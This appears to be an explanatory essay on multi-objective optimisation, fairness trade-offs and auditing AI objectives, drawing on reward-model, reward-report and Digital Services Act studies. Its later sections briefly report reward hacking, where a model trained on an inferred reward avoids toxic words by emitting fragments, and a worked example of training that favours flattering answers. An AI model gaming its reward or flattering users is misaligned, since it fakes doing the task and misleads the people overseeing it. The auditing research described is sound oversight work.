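An evolutionary algorithm can do without weights by comparing candidates directly. In Fonseca and Fleming's method, a candidate's rank depends on how many others beat it. One candidate beats another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. All the Pareto-optimal candidates in a population, including (4, 4), share the top rank. Rescaling a goal doesn't change the ranks as long as it keeps the scores in the same order. A small population tends to drift by chance towards one part of the Pareto-optimal set, so designers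 often penalise crowding to keep the options they show people reasonably varied.

Weights can also be reintroduced unnoticed. An early algorithm that J. D. Schaffer published in 1985 selected a share of each generation's parents on each goal separately and appeared to need no exchange rates. Other researchers later showed that it amounted to a weighted sum whose weights changed with the population. It tended to produce specialists for the same reason that no choice of weights selects (4, 4).

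In *On Values in Fairness Optimization with Machine Learning*, Champion (2025) asks which values are relevant to the choice between these methods. She considers predictive models that must be both accurate overall and fair to different groups. These aims usually conflict, and so do different definitions of fairness. For example, when the predicted outcome is more common in one group than another, a model generally cannot have both equal acceptance rates and equal error rates between groups.

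Champion distinguishes searches steered by priorities towards one compromise from searches that map the whole set of compromises. She calls the first kind "biased", though she doesn't mean unfair. In her view both reliably find Pareto-optimal models, so the choice between them has to rest on other values. A steered search is quicker if people want only one answer. A search that maps the set gives them finer control over the compromise and can update it as new data arrive. She would set priorities beforehand when decision-makers have clear requirements, and otherwise let them choose afterwards. They might then look for a "knee", a point on the curve where any further small gain on one goal would mean a large loss on another.

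Her evidence includes a comparison by Suyun Liu and Luis Nunes Vicente, who used both kinds of search to predict salaries while limiting disparities by gender or race. Each method did better in some places. But according to a footnote, the steered method could not map the set well enough for a comparison on problems with less regular curves. Champion concedes that this might be a reason to prefer one method on performance alone. Her argument is therefore strongest for problems with regular curves. Also, a method that returns only Pareto-optimal answers can still miss some of them, as the three policies show.

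Choosing afterwards has a political drawback that she does not discuss. People who choose from a finished list can see which option suits them and truthfully call it Pareto-optimal, even if it is as lopsided as (10, 0). Setting priorities beforehand makes this harder because nobody knows exactly who will benefit, but priorities set without knowing their effects can go badly wrong. The lung committee took a middle course by fixing the weights in advance, but only after looking at simulated results.

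### Whether one number is enough

Some researchers doubt that an agent needs more than one score. In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton propose that an agent could develop all the abilities people associate with intelligence by learning to maximise a single reward. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger, for example, has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and cope with other squirrels.

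Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022). They argue that an agent should receive a separate reward for each goal, much as animals have several drives. It could then learn several ways of behaving and switch between them when people's priorities changed, whereas an agent trained on a fixed combination of those rewards might have to learn again. They also think it dangerous to build a powerful agent that maximises one number, because it would have no reason to protect anything that number doesn't include.

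The two papers partly address different questions. Silver and his co-authors are explaining where abilities could come from, and a very able agent can still pursue an unsuitable objective. The example of (4, 4) counts against weighted sums but not against single scores in general, because a score equal to the smaller of the two amounts selects the compromise by 4 to 0. Even Freedman's rule, which puts the number of transplants before everything else, fits into one score if each transplant earns more points than all the tie-breaking scores could add up to. But a single score requires somebody to settle the ranking before the optimiser starts. Vamplew's case is most convincing where nobody can do that, or where the ranking will change.

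Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, go further and doubt that the ranking exists. Someone comparing three universities on teaching, cost and location might find that two of the three criteria favour Princeton over Stanford, two favour Stanford over Yale, and two favour Yale over Princeton. No score can reproduce these preferences, because Princeton would have to score higher than itself. This is a fair objection to the claim that a score describes what people want, but the applicant still has to choose a university and can't do so from these circular preferences alone.

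Kloumann and Tygert also draw on a theorem that Willard James and Charles Stein published in 1961. Suppose a statistician has one noisy measurement of each of three unrelated quantities, such as the weight of a parcel, the depth of a lake and the length of a bridge, all with errors of the same known size. Adjusting each measurement in a way that depends on all three gives a lower expected total of squared errors than using the measurements as they are, whatever the true values are. Kloumann and Tygert find it bizarre that a score should reward mixing unrelated data. The result is harmless if only the total matters, but less so if each estimate concerns a different person, because an adjustment that lowers the total can make one person's estimate worse.

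They propose imitating the law instead, which mostly forbids things and corrects problems as they arise, with judges to settle conflicts that no written rule anticipated. They believe that where people disagree or act in bad faith, clear boundaries hold up better than trying to find the best outcome within them. They also compare this to medicine, where a doctor tries to bring many test results into a normal range without combining them into one health score. They accept that a single objective may be enough for simple jobs, such as steering a robot vacuum cleaner.

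This suits decisions where many outcomes are acceptable, such as which of a thousand harmless posts to show somebody first, but it doesn't settle who should get a pair of lungs when forty patients are waiting. A prohibition can rule out choosing by race, but some rule or person must still put one patient first. If doctors decide case by case, they also trade some considerations off against others, although the trade-offs are harder to see.

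Problems can also be corrected quickly while keeping the score. The lung network noticed that type O patients were at a disadvantage because it was tracking transplant rates by blood type. Blood type already had its own term in the formula, so the network could correct the imbalance by changing the points.

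## Auditing an objective already in use

The lung network could check its formula against its own records, but outsiders who want to check an objective usually have less evidence. They may have only what a company or its researchers have written, or they may be able to download the model that does the scoring. Often they can see only what the system does.

### Reading the documents

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues looked for values in the papers that introduce new methods. They took the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence and recorded as a value any property presented as desirable, such as speed. They started with a short list of ethical principles and user rights and added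 other values as they found them. They also noted whether each paper connected its project to a need in society and whether it mentioned possible harms.

"The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research" identifies 59 values in 100 papers. Performance appeared in 96 per cent of the papers, generalisation (doing well on new data or tasks) in 89 per cent, building on past work in 88, quantitative evidence in 85, efficiency in 84 and novelty in 77. No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Sixty-eight per cent did not mention any societal need, and 98 per cent did not mention any possible harm. Of the other two papers, one discussed harm and one only mentioned it.

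The papers also made choices in how they defined performance and efficiency. They measured performance as average accuracy, with every case counting equally. Suppose a model is right for 95 per cent of 900 people from one group and 55 per cent of 100 people from another. Its average is 91 per cent, but it would be 75 per cent if the two groups counted equally. Of the papers that listed efficiency as a merit, only 15 per cent listed needing few resources as one. Many presented efficiency as a way to build larger models.

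Two readers annotating the same paper agreed 87 per cent of the time, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance. They agreed more on which values were most common, so the ranking is more reliable than any single label. Birhane and colleagues also conclude that the field's values concentrate power in large companies and elite universities. The counts are consistent with that conclusion but don't establish it, since researchers can want efficiency for many reasons. The sample ends in 2019, before NeurIPS began requiring statements about wider impact. Because authors write introductions to win over reviewers, the study shows what researchers think their field rewards, which may differ from what a particular system optimises.

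To document a system, its designers have to write down what it optimises. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a standard form for this. An earlier policy paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), presents the form as a companion to datasheets, which describe data, and model cards, which describe trained models.

| Section of the report | What the designers record |
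|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, and the dates when this reward applies |
| Optimisation intent | The goal in words, the measures in the reward, other measures they monitor, and known ways of gaming the reward |
| Institutional interface | Who is affected, whose interests the designers left out, and how people can contest a decision |
| Implementation | How they built the reward, how they scaled its terms against each other, and how they measure each quantity |
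| Evaluation | Tests before launch, surprises since, and the standards the system must meet |
| Maintenance | When they will revise the report, what would trigger an earlier revision, and a log of changes with the reasons for them |

On the form, designers list the measures they monitor but do not reward, such as differences between demographic groups, and explain why those measures are not in the reward. They keep revising the report because a system can change its surroundings. For example, routing apps sent so many drivers down a shortcut in Los Gatos, California, that suburban roads jammed. The designers choose how often to revise the report, explain their choice, and name events that would bring a revision forward, such as a monitored measure crossing a safety threshold or a demand from a group with the right to call for an audit.

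A report on the UK's liver score would have recorded the five-year limit and the reason for it. A patient group with the right to demand an audit could have called for the limit to be reconsidered when younger patients began waiting longer. But a report depends on what designers know and are willing to admit. Gilbert and colleagues wrote an example with the designers of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022. It includes good questions, such as which outputs would make Meta take the chatbot offline and who could veto its public operation. The paper gives other examples, but no evidence that writing a report changes a design.

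### What European law makes platforms disclose

The EU's Digital Services Act makes a small part of this compulsory. Under Article 27, online platforms other than small firms must explain the main parameters of their recommender systems, and any options users have for changing them, in plain language in their terms and conditions. The explanation must include at least the criteria that matter most in determining what a user sees and the reasons for the parameters' relative importance.

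The article does not mention numerical weights. A platform could say that replies matter more than likes because it wants to encourage conversation, without revealing whether a reply is worth 2 likes or, as at Twitter in 2023, 27. Regulators can also require the largest platforms to explain how their recommenders work and how they tested them, and these platforms must pay for an independent audit every year. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to apply for internal data to study the risks these platforms create.

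Enforcement has mostly concerned other duties. In January 2025 the European Commission asked X for internal documents about its recommender and recent changes to it. That June it made commitments by the online marketplace AliExpress legally binding, including some on the transparency of its recommendations. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Act. The fine concerned X's blue ticks, its advertising archive and its treatment of researchers who wanted data. In January 2026 the Commission extended its investigation of X to cover the switch to a ranker based on Grok. The following month it opened a case against the retailer Shein, partly over whether Shein properly discloses its recommender's main parameters. None of these steps penalised a company for describing its ranking badly. The Amsterdam ruling against Meta concerned the choice of feed, and the preliminary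 findings against TikTok concerned addictive design.

### Testing a reward model directly

An auditor who has the scoring model can test it directly instead of relying on its owner's description. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten open reward models, which learn from raters' choices to score a chatbot's answers. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for models built on Google's Gemma 2.

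Two models from the same developer produced very different rankings. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to "love", "wonder" and "hope". The one built on Llama put "freedom" first and scored "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. The Gemma model's lowest scores went to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama model's went mostly to fragments of computer code. Both gave very low scores to some words for minorities, and "homosexuals" came second from last in the Llama model. Christian and colleagues think this is probably because raters reject hateful answers, which often name these groups, so the model learns to give low scores to the names themselves.

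The researchers then compared the reward models with people, using 1.8 million choices from the website EloEverything, where users see two things from Wikipedia and choose which they rank higher. About 12,500 people made these choices, which covered more than 7,000 items, and the reward models scored the same items. For a random pair of items, the average model's order matched the people's about 65 per cent of the time, and two models' orders matched each other about 78 per cent of the time.

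| Item | Rank among people | Average rank among the ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Electronics | 78 | 3,966 |
| Black people | 203 | 6,591 |

EloEverything's users are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures, which the models did not. These differences could explain some of the disagreement, but probably not all of a drop from 203rd to 6,591st.

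The models also made finer distinctions among good answers than among bad ones. People ranked "The Holocaust" last, but most models ranked it substantially higher. Christian and colleagues suggest that this may happen because developers ask raters which answer is better and never which is worse. If so, the wording of the question makes reward models less sensitive where recognising harm matters most. The models also tended to score common words higher than rare ones, though nobody had asked raters to favour common words.

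An auditor might look for the source of such patterns in the raters' choices. *Value Imprint* (2024) describes a method for classifying the values in preference data and applies it to three public datasets, including one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. The most common values were wisdom/knowledge and information seeking. But such an audit could not have explained why one model favoured "love" and the other "freedom", because the developer had trained both on the same preferences.

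In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared how reward models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", and words about relationships, such as "friends". Reward models built on Llama ranked the achievement words higher than those built on Gemma did, and the Gemma models ranked the relationship words higher. The researchers traced this difference to the original language models, which already differed in the same way before preference training.

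The researchers then trained new reward models from both Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. Roughly 100,000 comparisons brought them close together, but the same number did not close the gap between either of them and Qwen, a third family of models. A developer who picks a base model for its performance therefore also picks some of its values, and an audit of the preference data would miss them.

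Most of these tests used one-word answers, which are a small part of what a chatbot writes. The tests also covered only open models. No major AI laboratory had released a reward model when Christian and colleagues wrote their 2025 paper, so the results do not show what the reward models behind the best-known chatbots favour.

### Inferring an objective from behaviour

An auditor who can see only behaviour can try to infer an objective that would explain it, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose a feed ranker scores posts on likes and replies, its owner keeps the weights secret, and an auditor can submit test posts. If the ranker puts a post with one reply above a post with 5 likes but below one with 10 likes, a reply is worth between 5 and 10 likes. If the post with one reply also ranks above one with 7 likes, the range narrows to between 7 and 10.

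The auditor can keep narrowing this range, but behaviour never determines the objective uniquely. Multiplying every weight by ten would leave the order unchanged, which is harmless. The ambiguity is more serious when two quantities always occur together. Suppose that in every post the auditor sees, each reply comes with ten extra seconds of reading. A ranker that gives 8 points for a reply and none for reading time will make the same choices as one that gives 3 points for a reply and half a point for each second, since 3 + 10 × 0.5 = 8. To tell them apart, the auditor needs a post that breaks the pattern, such as one that people read for a long time without replying.

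The auditor also has to assume that the system pursues its objective well. A ranker that predicts twice as many replies as people write will appear to weight replies twice as heavily as it does.

With a chatbot, an auditor may be able to see how likely each answer is before and after training. If training has found the best balance between reward and drift from the starting model, with *β* as the weight on drift, the difference in reward between answers *a* and *b* is

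reward(*a*) − reward(*b*) = *β* × [ln(new(*a*) ÷ old(*a*)) − ln(new(*b*) ÷ old(*b*))],

where old and new are the probabilities of an answer before and after training. Suppose training raises the share of flattering answers from 20 to 40 per cent and lowers the share of blunt ones from 80 to 60. The expression in brackets is then about 0.98. If *β* is 1, the reward model scored flattery about one point higher, but if *β* is 0.1, the gap was only a tenth of a point. An auditor who doesn't know *β* cannot tell which.

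Christian and colleagues (2026) used a version of this formula to calculate what reward would turn a Gemma model into a Llama model. That reward ranked "Freedom" first and "Love" second from last. Nobody had trained one model into the other, so the reward describes a difference between them that no developer had set as a goal. Inferring an objective from behaviour therefore doesn't show that anyone chose it.

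### Measuring how much remains uncertain

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) estimate a range of plausible objectives instead of picking one. To test the method on a known objective, they trained language models to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier's scores as the reward. They then paired short continuations of the same prompt, one from the trained model and one from the untrained model. The audit looks for a reward that scores the trained model's text higher.

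The method represents each text as a list of numbers taken from inside the language model, and the inferred reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. It starts with a wide range of possible values for each weight and uses the Bradley-Terry formula to narrow these ranges as it goes through the pairs. The researchers divided the pairs into five batches and used the ranges from each batch as the starting point for the next.

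The sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances measures the remaining uncertainty, so a lower total means that fewer objectives still fit. For one model, Llama-3.2-1B, the total was −196 with a single round and −897 with five. Both versions identified the trained model's text in about three-quarters of pairs, so accuracy alone would not have shown that the single-round version left more uncertainty about the objective.

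The improvement is smaller than those totals suggest. Llama-3.2-1B represents a text with 2,048 numbers, so the change is spread over 2,048 weights and reduces the variance of a typical weight by about 29 per cent. An exact calculation would give the same result whether the same evidence came in one batch or five, so the reduction must come from either extra data or the method's approximations.

One of these approximations treats the uncertainty about each weight as independent of the others. In the example of replies and reading time, the evidence determines only the combined value of 8 points, but this method would give a narrow range for each weight. It therefore tends to understate the ambiguity that matters most to an auditor.

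A more convincing test was to train the original model on the inferred reward. With the reward from the first batch, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". This reward hacking showed that the inferred objective was still wrong. With the rewards from later batches, the model wrote coherent text, and toxicity fell about as much as under the true reward.

The uncertainty estimates also helped find unusual texts. The researchers planted irrelevant keywords in some prompts and compared the resulting texts with ordinary ones. When one text of each kind was drawn at random, the uncertainty estimate was higher for the text from the altered prompt 86 to 88 per cent of the time. Toxicity scores identified that text only 55 to 58 per cent of the time, little better than chance.

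The largest model in these tests had 8 billion parameters, and the texts were only about 20 tokens long. When the researchers tried a less clear-cut goal, helpfulness, the method identified the preferred text in about 73 per cent of pairs, and using a larger model hardly improved this. Someone auditing a commercial chatbot would rarely have access to the version from before training or to the model's internal numbers. Because the method compares two versions of a model, it finds only what training changed, and would probably miss a preference for freedom over love that both versions had inherited.

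### Finding what an objective leaves out

An omitted value is harder to find than a badly chosen weight. The delivery firm's planner, for example, sends lorries past a primary school. An auditor who recorded only delay and fuel could work out that a litre is worth 2.5 minutes and predict every route correctly, without learning that the objective leaves out the children's safety. To discover the omission, the auditor would have to compare two routes with the same delay and fuel, only one of which passes the school, and find that the planner scores them equally. A reward model can be tested the same way, with two answers that differ only in whether they harm somebody outside the conversation. Equal scores would suggest that the model either gives no weight to the harm or failed to recognise it.

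Either test requires somebody to think of the missing value first. Birhane and colleagues could report that no paper mentioned justice because their list included ethical principles from the start. If they had recorded only what the papers praised, they could easily have overlooked its absence. Christian and colleagues similarly needed a human ranking to show how far the models undervalued some items. Documentation can help if it covers omissions, as Reward Reports do by requiring designers to name affected groups whose interests they left out.

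A list of a ranker's main parameters is less useful for this purpose, because even a complete and truthful list covers only what the ranker uses. The Digital Services Act partly makes up for this by requiring the largest platforms to assess risks to matters such as elections, children and mental health, whether or not these affect the ranking score. But the companies make these assessments themselves, and the people harmed may notice problems the companies miss, as a patient group did with the liver score's five-year limit.
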